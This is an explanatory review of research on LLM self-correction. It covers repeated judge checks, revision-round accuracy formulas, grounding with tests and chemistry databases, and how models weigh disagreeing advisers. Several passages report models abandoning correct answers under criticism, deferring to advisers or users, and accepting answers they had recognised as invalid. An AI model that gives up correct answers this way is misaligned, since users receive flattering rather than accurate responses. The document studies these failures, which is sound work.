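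Asking the same judge again gives less protection than it would if the judge's mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, each further acceptance would multiply the odds that the answer is correct by the same factor, and a few checks would be enough for near certainty. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes the case where some errors fool the judge more reliably than others. The wrong answers that survive the first check are then disproportionately the convincing ones, so each later check catches a smaller share of the wrong answers that reach it.

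In Han's example, half of the answers are right at first, and the judge accepts every right answer and an average of 30% of wrong ones. If the judge's mistakes were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, only 95.3% would be right, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about 20 times what a developer who assumed independence would expect. These figures are calculated from a model, not measured, but correlated mistakes make repeated checks less effective whatever the particular numbers.

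Errors that fool the judge every time also limit accuracy, however many checks the system runs. Suppose 70% of answers are right and the judge never catches a tenth of the wrong ones. Then 3 wrong answers remain for every 70 right ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers can't exceed about 96%. Han concludes that using a judge with different weaknesses, such as a model from another family or a test, is better than adding more checks of the same kind. Aksu proves that a series of judges that all read the same evidence can't do better than the best possible decision from that evidence.

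### What happens over many rounds

Systems often revise more than once, and every round involves another decision about which answer to keep. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive where this leads when the system accepts every revision and the recovery rate R and the harm rate H stay the same. Adding the change from a single round to the accuracy A before it gives:

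**new accuracy = A(1 − H) + (1 − A)R**

Accuracy stops changing at the break-even level, R/(R + H). Subtracting this limit from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by 1 − R − H. After t rounds, then:

**accuracy = limit − (1 − R − H)^t × (limit − draft accuracy)**

With R = 35% and H = 5%, accuracy approaches a limit of 87.5%, and each round closes 40% of the remaining gap. Accuracy that starts at 95% falls to 92% after one round and 90.2% after two, while accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 65% and then 74%. With enough rounds, the quality of the first answer makes almost no difference.

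Yang and colleagues estimated R and H from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five. They tested some of the possible combinations of eight models and eight sets of questions, and the predicted curves closely followed the measured ones. They also replaced Llama3-8B's drafts with mixtures of right and wrong answers, varying the starting accuracy from 0% to 100%, and the accuracy converged to the same level each time. When they asked the same model "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell with each round towards a limit below its starting accuracy.

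An acceptance rule changes the limit. If it lets through a share a of the repairs and a share b of the breakages, the effective rates are aR and bH, and the limit becomes aR/(aR + bH). The judge from the 1,000-draft example would have these effects, again with R = 35% and H = 5%:

| Accuracy (%) | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept every revision** | 95.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
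| **Middle threshold** | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| **Strict threshold** | 95.0 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 97.7 |
| **Accept every revision** | 50.0 | 65.0 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| **Middle threshold** | 50.0 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 94.9 |
| **Strict threshold** | 50.0 | 55.1 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 97.7 |

The strict threshold has the highest limit, but when half the drafts are wrong, it takes about 26 rounds to overtake the middle threshold. In the first two rounds, accepting everything works better than either threshold.

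The rule for q implies that the threshold on the judge's score should rise as the drafts improve, even though the threshold on q stays at 0.5 when λ = 1. When half of the drafts are right, R and H imply that seven out of eight decisive revisions are repairs. Even after the judge has rejected a revision at the middle threshold, the chance that it is a repair is about two in three, so the system should still accept it. When 95% of the drafts are right, only about 27% of decisive revisions are repairs, and the judge needs strong evidence to justify a change. A judge tuned on less accurate drafts will therefore accept too many revisions when the drafts are more accurate.

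If the judge never accepts a breakage, accuracy approaches 100% over repeated rounds for any recovery rate above zero. With R = 35% and half the drafts right, accuracy would be 67.5% after one round, about 79% after two and 94% after five. Yang and colleagues simulated such a judge with the answer key, and accuracy did approach 100%. In programming, tests can come close to this kind of judge. A-ProS stops as soon as a program passes, so it never loses a solution. On 167 problems from the finals of an international student contest, GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 increased the number solved from 39 to 90 in three rounds.

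### When the rates don't stay the same

The theory's weak point is its assumption that the recovery rate, R, stays constant. Suppose that half of the wrong drafts each have a 70% chance of repair, the other half have none, and revision breaks nothing. The recovery rate is 35% in the first round. By the second round, most of the repairable errors are gone and the recovery rate among the remaining wrong drafts is only 16%, so a forecast based on the first round would be far too optimistic.

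A levelling-off in accuracy is not enough to show this, because the theory also predicts one. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rarely kept rising after one or two rounds and often fluctuated slightly, which is compatible with constant rates. The share of remaining errors that each round repairs is a better test. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), systems working on images had succeeded on about 62% of tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. The second attempt solved 21% of the remaining tasks, the third 17%, and the fourth and fifth only about 8% each. The later plans mostly repeated earlier ones with small changes.

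Other results support this, at least for strong models. Tao and colleagues ran up to five passes and found that revisions after the first added almost no new information. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and few after that. If it had kept correcting 20% of the remaining errors each round, it would have corrected nearly 50% by the third. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving and reached 68% and 61%. The paper's explanation is that most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, while DeepSeek more often set the problem up wrongly.

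A-ProS shows that the rate can also rise. On the contest problems, GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 solved 20% of the remaining problems in the first round of revision, 15% in the second and 13% in the third. With GPT-4, the rate rose from 4.6% to 5.5% and then 5.8%, though each figure rests on only seven or eight solved problems. Both models saw all of their earlier attempts and hints, whereas Yang and colleagues' theory assumes that the model sees only its latest answer. When Tabassum and colleagues removed this history in a test on 47 problems, GPT-5 solved 14 instead of 19. This suggests that the history helps, but the difference could be due to chance. Without the history, GPT-5 also repeated the same type of failure in 42% of its unsuccessful revisions, compared with 12% when it could see the history.

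The harm rate, H, can change too. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when given the same instructions plus material from another model. A harm rate measured with a short prompt may therefore be far too low for a later round, when the prompt contains several critiques and attempts. Yang and colleagues found that the two rates stayed nearly constant from round to round, but they show this only for Llama3-8B, in a set-up that just repeated the question.

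The judge's rates are also likely to drift, for the reason Han gives for repeated checks. Wrong answers that the judge chooses over right revisions will tend to survive each round, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones for which it rejects correct revisions. The limit in the table will then be too high, because it assumes that the judge keeps accepting 80% of repairs.

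## What does outside evidence add that a second look does not?

A judge that reads only the question and the answer can use only the information it already has, however many times it rereads them. A test, a search engine or a database can add new information. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, and often on which input. A database can supply the missing fact. If a model gives the wrong formula for the antibiotic ampicillin, a warning that the formula is wrong leaves the model to guess again, whereas a database entry gives the correct formula, C₁₆H₁₉N₃O₄S.

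### Early evidence from search results and tests

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had models check their answers with a tool, write a critique based on the result and then revise. For questions of fact, the model wrote search queries and received up to 400 characters from the top web page. For arithmetic, it wrote a program and saw the result of running it. In the control condition the procedure was the same but without the tool, so the model had to make up the evidence itself. These are ChatGPT's results, with F1 (the overlap in words with a reference answer) for the three sets of factual questions and accuracy for GSM8K:

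| | Draft | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AmbigNQ** | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| **HotpotQA** | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| **TriviaQA** | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| **GSM8K** | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |

Search added 7.6, 6.8 and 1.8 points over the model's invented evidence, while running the program added only 1.2. A likely reason is that a web page can contain a fact the model never learned, whereas a school arithmetic problem already states every number the model needs.

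The study's largest effect is less informative because Gou and colleagues used the same toxicity scorer to guide the model's revisions and to grade the results. ChatGPT's chance of producing a toxic passage in 25 tries fell from 19% to 4% when it revised with the scorer and rose to 22% when it revised without it.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) examines how the quality of the explanation accompanying a failed test affects GPT-4's repairs. For each of 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests, the study collected two explanations of the failure from human programmers and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then tried 25 repairs per explanation. It succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

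The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be plainly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The programmers expressed doubt in seven explanations, and GPT-4 never did. In both conditions GPT-4 had definite evidence that the program had failed, so the difference came from the explanation of why it failed.

### Test results against a fresh attempt

Olausson and colleagues also compared repairing programs with writing more of them. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, it solved 5% more problems than with 20 new programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 new programs.

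More recent experiments explain why repair can lose. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, used Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They gave Qwen3.6-27B four attempts at each of 167 hard problems and varied what the prompt contained about an earlier failure:

| In the prompt, besides the problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| **Only an instruction to write a correct proof** | 45 |
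| **The error message** | 41 |
| **The failed proof** | 18 |
| **The failed proof and its error message** | 40 |
| **The failed proof and another problem's error message** | 26 or 27 |

The correct error message helped much more than one from a different proof, so its content mattered. But it only offset the harm from showing the model its failed proof, which Qwen copied exactly in about one attempt in six. Most of the recovery came on proofs written in an outdated version of Lean's syntax, where the error message identified the obsolete syntax. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover, solved 34 of 137 problems by starting again, but only 12 when given its failed proof and the error message.

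Small programming models behave similarly. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) allowed up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of tasks with fresh attempts, but 68.8% when it saw its failed program, whether with the test output or only a notice of failure. With 7 billion parameters, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found that test results helped more than filler text, with 26 successes against 11 on 290 hard cases, but fresh attempts also produced 26.

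Fresh attempts did better in these results only because a test or proof checker could identify the successful one. Without such a check, the system would have had to vote or guess. In programming and formal proof, outside evidence may therefore be more useful for deciding which answer to accept than for prompting a revision.

The evidence also has to contain information that didn't come from the model. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, ran the same repair loop with official tests and with tests the model had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 89.0% on a set of basic programming problems. After two rounds it reached 94.5% with the official tests but fell to 79.3% with its own. Part of the gain with the official tests is the answer-key effect again, because the loop left alone any program that passed. The score fell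 with Claude's own tests because only 57% of its test sets had the right expected output throughout, so correct programs often failed. When Claude saw the values of the program's variables during the run instead of a verdict based on its own expected outputs, it finished at 87.2%.

Stronger coding agents have a related problem. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, had Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) fix real software bugs. The agents fixed 69.75% on average when they could run code freely and 68.5% when the researchers told them not to and left the project's software uninstalled, a difference that could be due to chance. Each agent failed to fix some bugs under both conditions. When it had run tests on those bugs, its own tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in every case for Codex. Although a computer ran those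 tests, the agent had chosen what to test, so a misunderstanding of the bug could affect both the test and the fix.

### Checking chemistry against a database

Reference databases avoid this problem where they apply, because the model has no influence on their contents. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a correction loop around several of them, including PubChem for molecules and the Materials Project for crystals. It works as follows:

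1. The model answers, and a program extracts claims it can check, such as "ampicillin" paired with a formula.
2. The program tests each claim, starting with cheap rules about whether a formula is well formed and moving on to database entries where necessary.
3. If the claim disagrees with the reference, the program flags it. A formula has to match exactly, while a number may differ within a set tolerance.
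4. The system puts the reference value into a new prompt.
5. The model writes its answer again.

No language model takes part in the checking, so every flag traces back to a database entry or a fixed rule.

The researchers tested four models on 528 prompts. Among answers that stated a formula, the share with a wrong one fell from 22% to 4%. Of the 444 prompt-model pairs they could compare directly, 86 went from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. The loop supplied a reference value for about 31% of answers, which is 3.2 times fewer retrievals than supplying one every time. That count leaves out the checks, and database entries settled almost half of the claims checked, so the saving in actual look-ups is probably smaller.

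The gate also didn't make formulas more accurate than looking everything up. When Polat and colleagues looked up every compound live in PubChem, only 0.2% of the stated formulas were wrong and 4.8% of answers had none, for a total failure rate of about 5%. The loop failed on 25% of answers, counting a missing formula as an error. The failure rate was 43% when every prompt included the right facts, but that figure overstates the errors, because in about two-thirds of the answers counted as missing a formula, the right one was in the text in a form that the program couldn't link to the compound. Looking everything up worked badly for crystals, where the live search found usable entries for only about a fifth of the materials.

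### How much error remains

Polat and colleagues derive the remaining error by splitting the recovery rate and the harm rate into two steps each. The loop corrects a wrong answer only if it flags the answer, with probability d (detection recall), and the model then repairs it, with probability s (repair success), so the recovery rate is d·s. The loop spoils a right answer only if it flags the answer by mistake, with probability f, and the model breaks it while rewriting, with probability b, so the harm rate is f·b. If e is the share of answers that are wrong at first, then:

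**remaining error = e(1 − d·s) + (1 − e)·f·b**

The split makes it possible to see which step is holding the system back.

For formulas, e was 0.22, d was 0.82 and s was 0.97. If false flags never turn a right answer wrong, the predicted remaining error is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. This agreement is a little lucky, because counting the six formulas that went from right to wrong would add about 1.4 points to the prediction. The identity is exact, so any mismatch must come from the inputs. One probable source is that the loop generated its own first answers instead of starting from the baseline's, so some answers differed for reasons unrelated to correction.

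### Why detection was the bottleneck

Once the loop flagged a wrong answer, the model corrected it 80% to 97% of the time, whether the claim was a formula, a crystal's symmetry or a formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). This is unsurprising because the model mostly had to copy a value from the prompt. But when PaLM 2 was given the location of a mistake, it still had to work out most of the correction itself.

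Detection varied far more than repair. The loop caught 82% of wrong formulas but only 19% of wrong formation energies. At first, 31% of formation energies were wrong, so with 19% detection, even perfect repair would remove only 0.31 × 0.19, or about 6 percentage points of error. If the loop had caught these errors as often as it caught wrong formulas, it would have removed about 20 points, even at the lowest repair rate of 80%. The measured error fell by 7 points, to 24%. This drop is slightly larger than the calculated maximum, presumably because the loop's first answers again differed from the baseline's.

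Many of the misses happened because the program failed to read the text, not because of the chemistry. It has to find a value and attach it to the right substance before it can check anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and the loop left them uncorrected because the model wrote the numbers as subscript characters that the program couldn't read. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong, and the loop detected none of the 57 errors available to it. A program that reads more formats would help these models more than a better prompt for the rewrite.

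### Warnings that come without a fact

To test whether the database caused the gains, Polat and colleagues also had the models critique and revise their answers without tools. Errors in formulas and crystal symmetry changed by at most one point. On formation energies, self-critique fixed 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong, raising the error from 31% to 38%.

Some of that harm may be an artefact, because the program misread one typographic form of the minus sign, which the models used more in some conditions than in others. The researchers checked its effect on a more elaborate method in which the model writes and answers its own verification questions. With the minus signs read correctly, that method had an error of 29.5%, hardly better than the original 31.3%. There is therefore stronger evidence that self-critique failed to help than that it did damage.

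Another control added a consistency check to the database check. If a model's repeated answers to the same question disagreed widely, the system flagged the answer and asked for a new one. The system caught about 94% of wrong formation energies, up from 19%, but accuracy did not improve. The check also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, because the model's answers varied whether or not the first one was right. It provided no reference value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the rewrite. In the formula, d rose, but s fell and f became very large.

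Repeated answers were more useful when the system chose among them. Picking the top-ranked of eight answers gave an error of 21% on formation energies, compared with 24% for the database loop, but it took eight model calls per answer instead of about 1.75. The database loop had the lower error on formulas. Polat and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model has learned the answer. A model that has learned a value and recalls it unreliably may well get it right in one of eight answers, but no number of attempts will supply the formula of a rare compound it never learned.

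Database checks also give a better measure of confidence than the model's own estimate. The share of an answer's checked claims that passed had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence. Rescaling that share on separate examples reduced its error to 0.060.

### When the evidence misleads

A reference value can be accurate but still be the wrong one to compare with. The band gap of a material is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. The Materials Project database lists calculated band gaps that are 1 to 2 electronvolts below measured values, while the models usually gave the measured ones. A simple check against the database flagged 116 band gaps as errors, but 107 of them were correct measured values. When Polat and colleagues accepted either kind of value, the error rate dropped from 34.6% to zero.

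When there are no real errors to fix, e is zero and the loop can only do harm. Models readily copy a reference value, which helps with formulas but would then introduce errors, since a model told to correct its band gap would probably replace a measured value with a calculated one. For formation energies, measured and calculated values differ by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average, and accepting either kind made just nine more answers count as correct. A developer therefore has to decide whether a question calls for a measured or a calculated value before running the check.

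Wrong evidence can leave a model worse off than no evidence. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave models a search tool for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with proper search results, 52.7 when the tool returned nothing, and 2.8 in an extreme test where it always returned passages from the wrong pages. In a milder test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first result was misleading but later ones could be right. The model scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 with proper results and 22.3 with none. A system that can query a second source has some protection against one bad result.

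### Where little is left to correct

Two of the four main models in the chemistry study had few wrong formulas to correct:

| Wrong formulas (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 1 | 0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 10 | 8 |
| **DeepSeek v4 Pro** | 20 | 2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 46 | 1 |

Only the last two gains were statistically significant. On 35 physical constants, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 began with every answer right, and the loop lowered their accuracy to 94.3% and 97.1%. This happened because correct answers were flagged as wrong. The drop disappeared after the researchers corrected an outdated reference value for one constant, whose value depends on the assumed pressure.

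Strong models still have gaps in their knowledge of rarer facts. On the half-lives of 63 isotopes, from familiar ones to the superheavy and exotic, the loop raised accuracy from 81% to 91% overall and from 44% to 76% on the rarest group. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 82% to 93% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 88% to 99%. These two gains are less certain than the overall one because they aren't clearly significant after correction for multiple tests.

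Outside evidence also has to bear on the final answer to improve it. Polat and colleagues tested the loop on 52 tasks that used a checkable fact as one step, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. Accuracy was 83% before the loop and 80% after, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an audit of 205 flags, 203 concerned claims that didn't affect the final answer, and the rewriting they triggered spoiled some correct answers. Accuracy rose to 90% when the system also calculated the final quantity from the verified facts and checked it. Most of the improvement came from Qwen3-235B, which rose from 73% to 100%.

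## How much should a model yield to an adviser who disagrees?

A database entry can settle a question, but much outside feedback is only another opinion. A user, a colleague or a second model gives a different answer, and there is no reference value to check it against. How much the model should yield then depends on how often the adviser is right and how often the model is right when it is this confident.

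### The rule for two options

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model has confidence c in its draft, and this confidence is calibrated, so drafts like this one are right a fraction c of the time. An adviser who is right a fraction a of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, picks the other answer. Either the draft is right and the adviser is wrong, which has probability c(1 − a), or the draft is wrong and the adviser is right, which has probability (1 − c)a. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, compares the first case with the total:

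**probability that the draft is right = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]**

This is above one half exactly when c is greater than a, so the model should keep its answer if its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy and switch otherwise.

Suppose an adviser who is right 80% of the time disagrees with the model's draft. If the model's confidence was 0.7, the probability that the draft is right falls to 0.14/0.38, or 0.37, and the model should switch. If its confidence was 0.95, the probability falls only to 0.19/0.23, or 0.83, and the model should keep its answer. Both conclusions assume that spoiling a right answer is as bad as leaving a wrong one. If it is three times as bad, the acceptance threshold of 0.75 from earlier applies, and the model should keep its draft even at a confidence of 0.7, because the adviser's answer has only a 63% chance of being right.

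A model that follows this rule can score higher than it or the adviser would alone. Suppose the model is calibrated, with 95% confidence on half the questions and 60% on the other half, and the adviser is right 80% of the time on both halves. Alone, the model would score 77.5% and the adviser 80%. The model would score 87.5% if it kept its own answers on the first half and took the adviser's on the second. If it instead reported 77.5% confidence on every question, it would still be calibrated, but it would follow the adviser every time and score 80%.

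Overconfidence also removes the benefit. A model that always reports 0.95 but is right 70% of the time will disagree with the 80% adviser on 380 of 1,000 questions, and the adviser will be right on 240 of those. With 0.95 as its input, the formula gives 0.83, so the model keeps its answer every time and gets 700 questions right, when it could have got 800 by yielding. Underconfidence can lose even more right answers. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 0.7 would yield to the same adviser on every disagreement and drop from 950 right answers to 800.

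### More than two options

When a question has more than two options, the adviser's answer can be the better choice even if the adviser's accuracy is lower than the model's confidence. Suppose there are four options, and the model gives a probability of 0.70 to its own answer, 0.15 to the adviser's and 0.15 to the other two together. The adviser is right 65% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, so it picks any particular wrong option with probability 0.35/3, or about 0.117.

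| | Model's confidence before | Chance of this advice if the option is right | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model's answer** | 0.70 | 0.117 | 0.082 | 41.5% |
| **Adviser's answer** | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.098 | 49.6% |
| **Other two options** | 0.15 | 0.117 | 0.018 | 8.9% |

Switching is right here, even though 0.65 is less than 0.70. If the adviser were wrong, it could have picked any of three options, so picking the one the model already ranked second would be a mild coincidence.

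Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the rule for any number of options. If the adviser's errors fall evenly on the wrong options, its advice multiplies the odds of its answer against any other by a/(1 − a) times the number of wrong options. In the example, that is 1.86 × 3, or about 5.6, so the model should switch unless it gave its own answer more than 5.6 times the probability it gave the adviser's. The ratio in the table was 4.7, so switching was correct. If the model had spread its remaining 0.30 probability evenly over the three alternatives, the ratio would have been 7 and it should have kept its answer. Applying the rule therefore requires the probability the model gave the adviser's answer as well as its confidence in its own draft.

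### Advisers who make the same mistakes

An adviser that learned from similar data will tend to fail on the same questions as the model, so its overall accuracy will overstate how much it can help. The formula should instead use the adviser's accuracy on questions where the model is in doubt. Suppose an adviser is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, for an average of 80%, and the model has a confidence of 0.7 in its draft answer to a hard question. If the formula uses the average, the draft has a 37% chance of being right and the model should switch. If it uses the adviser's accuracy on hard questions, the chance is 56% and the model should keep its answer.

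Shared errors also make particular wrong answers more likely. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the right answer is 127. A model prone to the same slip will already give 137 a fairly high probability, so the calculator's result will seem to confirm it. In the four-option question, suppose that when the model is right and the adviser is wrong, the adviser picks the model's second choice 80% of the time. Random errors would land there a third of the time. The chance that the adviser recommends the second choice when the model is right then rises from 0.117 to 0.28. This makes the model's answer twice as likely as the adviser's, so the model should now keep its answer.

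Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. Suppose a model is right on 70% of two-option questions and its adviser on 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% of the questions, and 90% of the answers they agree on are right. If both are wrong on 15%, only 81% of those answers are right. Different language models share many errors, as the next section describes, so a second model's agreement is usually weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests.

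### How models respond to a stated accuracy

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the ideal rule by asking each question twice. The first time, a model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. The second time, the prompt also described another language model, trained on the same dataset, with a stated accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%.

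The researchers invented the adviser and made it agree with the model's draft, disagree with it or give no answer. They also either showed the model its draft or replaced it with "xx". A language model's only record of an exchange is its prompt, so hiding the draft removes it completely, which would be impossible with people. The main model tested was Google's Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of conditions.

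Across all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its draft and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 39.2% of cases with the draft visible and 85.0% with the draft hidden. With the draft visible, it never changed its answer unless the adviser disagreed. Seeing the draft also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points when there was no advice, although its own earlier answer contained no new information about the city.

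Kumaran and colleagues conclude from further experiments that the model favors an answer because the answer is its own. Copying can't explain the effect, because on a task of picking the even number, Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had swapped in a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. The effect also appeared when the prompt supplied latitudes for invented cities, so it doesn't depend on recalling facts. But it disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model, with Gemma switching about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

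With the draft hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. Questions where the ideal change is tiny can inflate these ratios. The average final confidence doesn't have this problem, and it was 30 points too low after opposing advice.

The researchers also found the confidence above which Gemma kept most of its answers, again with the draft hidden and the adviser disagreeing:

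| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| **60%** | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| **70%** | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row shows the clearest failure. An adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information, and the prompt stated that 50% was random chance, yet Gemma still switched most answers it held with less than 0.77 confidence. Gemma went abruptly from switching its answers to keeping them around each of these levels, which Kumaran and colleagues describe as a striking feature of its behavior. The ideal rule makes the same abrupt change at c = a, so Gemma's error was that its cut-off was far too high.

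Two larger models showed the same imbalance. The last two columns compare the models' final confidence in their drafts with the ideal, in percentage points:

| | Effect of opposing advice (ideal = 1) | Effect of supporting advice (ideal = 1) | Confidence after opposing advice, draft hidden | Confidence after opposing advice, draft shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 2.58 | 1.10 | −30.0 | +8.6 |
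| **Gemma 3 27B** | 3.40 | 1.26 | −33.8 | +0.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 2.44 | 1.08 | −31.2 | −25.0 |

In an ordinary chat, the model can see its draft, so the last column is closest to normal use. For the two Gemma models, attachment to the draft roughly cancels out the overreaction to criticism, so their confidence is close to ideal on average. This cancellation is a coincidence, and it doesn't happen for GPT-4o, which gave up its answer in 83.8% of disagreements even when it could see that answer. Hiding the draft from the Gemma models, or presenting it as someone else's, would make them worse at handling disagreement, because it would remove the attachment but not the overreaction.

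OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed 18.1% of its answers when it could see them and 42.6% when it couldn't. The researchers had no access to its probabilities, so they could not compare its confidence with the ideal. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), so it wasn't following the advice sensibly. To check whether the pattern extends beyond questions about cities, the researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behavior on four-option factual questions. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's behavior on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

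One possible cause is training on human ratings, which can reward models for deferring to whoever they are talking to. Kumaran and colleagues argue that deference alone doesn't explain the behavior, because a deferential model should overreact to agreement as well as to criticism. They propose two separate mechanisms: the model reacts too strongly to contradiction, and when it can see its draft, it treats the draft as evidence that the answer is correct.

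People tend to err in the opposite direction. In studies where people revise an estimate after hearing advice, they move toward the advice but stay too close to their first estimate. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) summarizes this research, including Yaniv (2004) and a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006). One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. But people don't always give advice too little weight. In an experiment by Krügel and colleagues with 1,269 people, 70% judged it right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others after ChatGPT argued for it, compared with 27% after it argued against it. Advice without any argument had about the same effect.

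### Tests on newer models

Kawada and Kellis tested 12 models, including members of the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. They measured how likely each model considered an answer before any advice, then presented that answer as a tool's output or a user's statement. Their theory adds one parameter to Bayes' rule, the weight w that a model gives to its original view:

**new odds = (original odds)^w × effect of the advice**

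The odds compare the model's draft with the adviser's answer, and w is the weight the model gives to its own earlier work. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1. In all nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their earlier work less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

Suppose a model assigns its draft odds of 9 to 1 over the only alternative, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time picks the alternative. Under Bayes' rule, the disagreement divides those odds by 4, leaving 2.25 to 1 in favor of the draft. With w = 0.4, the original odds count as only 2.4 to 1. Dividing by 4 then gives 0.6 to 1, so the model switches away from a draft it should have kept, even though it weighted the advice correctly.

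A low w could also help explain the lopsided results from the latitude questions. Suppose a model discounts its own confidence and also gives the adviser too much weight. When the adviser agrees, these errors offset each other and the final confidence can be about right, but when the adviser disagrees, both push the model away from its draft. The model would then overreact to criticism even without any special sensitivity to being contradicted, though this explanation is a conjecture.

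The model discounts its current view each time it receives a message, so the discounts compound. At w = 0.4, two messages reduce the weight of the original view to 0.16. The later message also counts more than the earlier one, whereas under Bayes' rule the order of independent pieces of evidence does not affect the conclusion. Kawada and Kellis report that models given two messages showed the order effects their theory predicts.

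The same advice also helped or harmed depending on how good the model already was at the problem. On problems that models almost never solved alone, a wrong answer close to the right one raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they could usually solve, similar wrong answers lowered it, in one case from 76.3% to 22.4%. This follows partly from the c > a rule, since a better model needs a better adviser. But an ideal model would never lose accuracy on average by receiving advice, because it could ignore it. According to the fitted curves, five of the nine models had a range of problems on which even an adviser that was always right would have lowered their accuracy.

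With an adviser that is right 80% of the time and otherwise gives near misses, all nine models were more accurate if they always consulted it than if they never did. This assumes that problems are spread evenly over the range of difficulty studied. Compared with consulting the adviser only where it helps, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

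The model was most easily persuaded of mistakes it was already inclined to make. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65.4% of cases when someone else proposed it, compared with 6.4% for other wrong answers of similar size. This is reasonable in itself, since Bayes' rule requires a model to be more easily persuaded of an answer that already seemed likely. But it makes advisers that share the model's weaknesses dangerous, because the model is least likely to reject their errors.

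Models also accepted answers they could recognise as wrong. On Boolean satisfiability problems, whose answers are easy to check, the 12 models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately. For such tasks, asking the model to check first won't protect the answer unless a program acts on the model's verdict.

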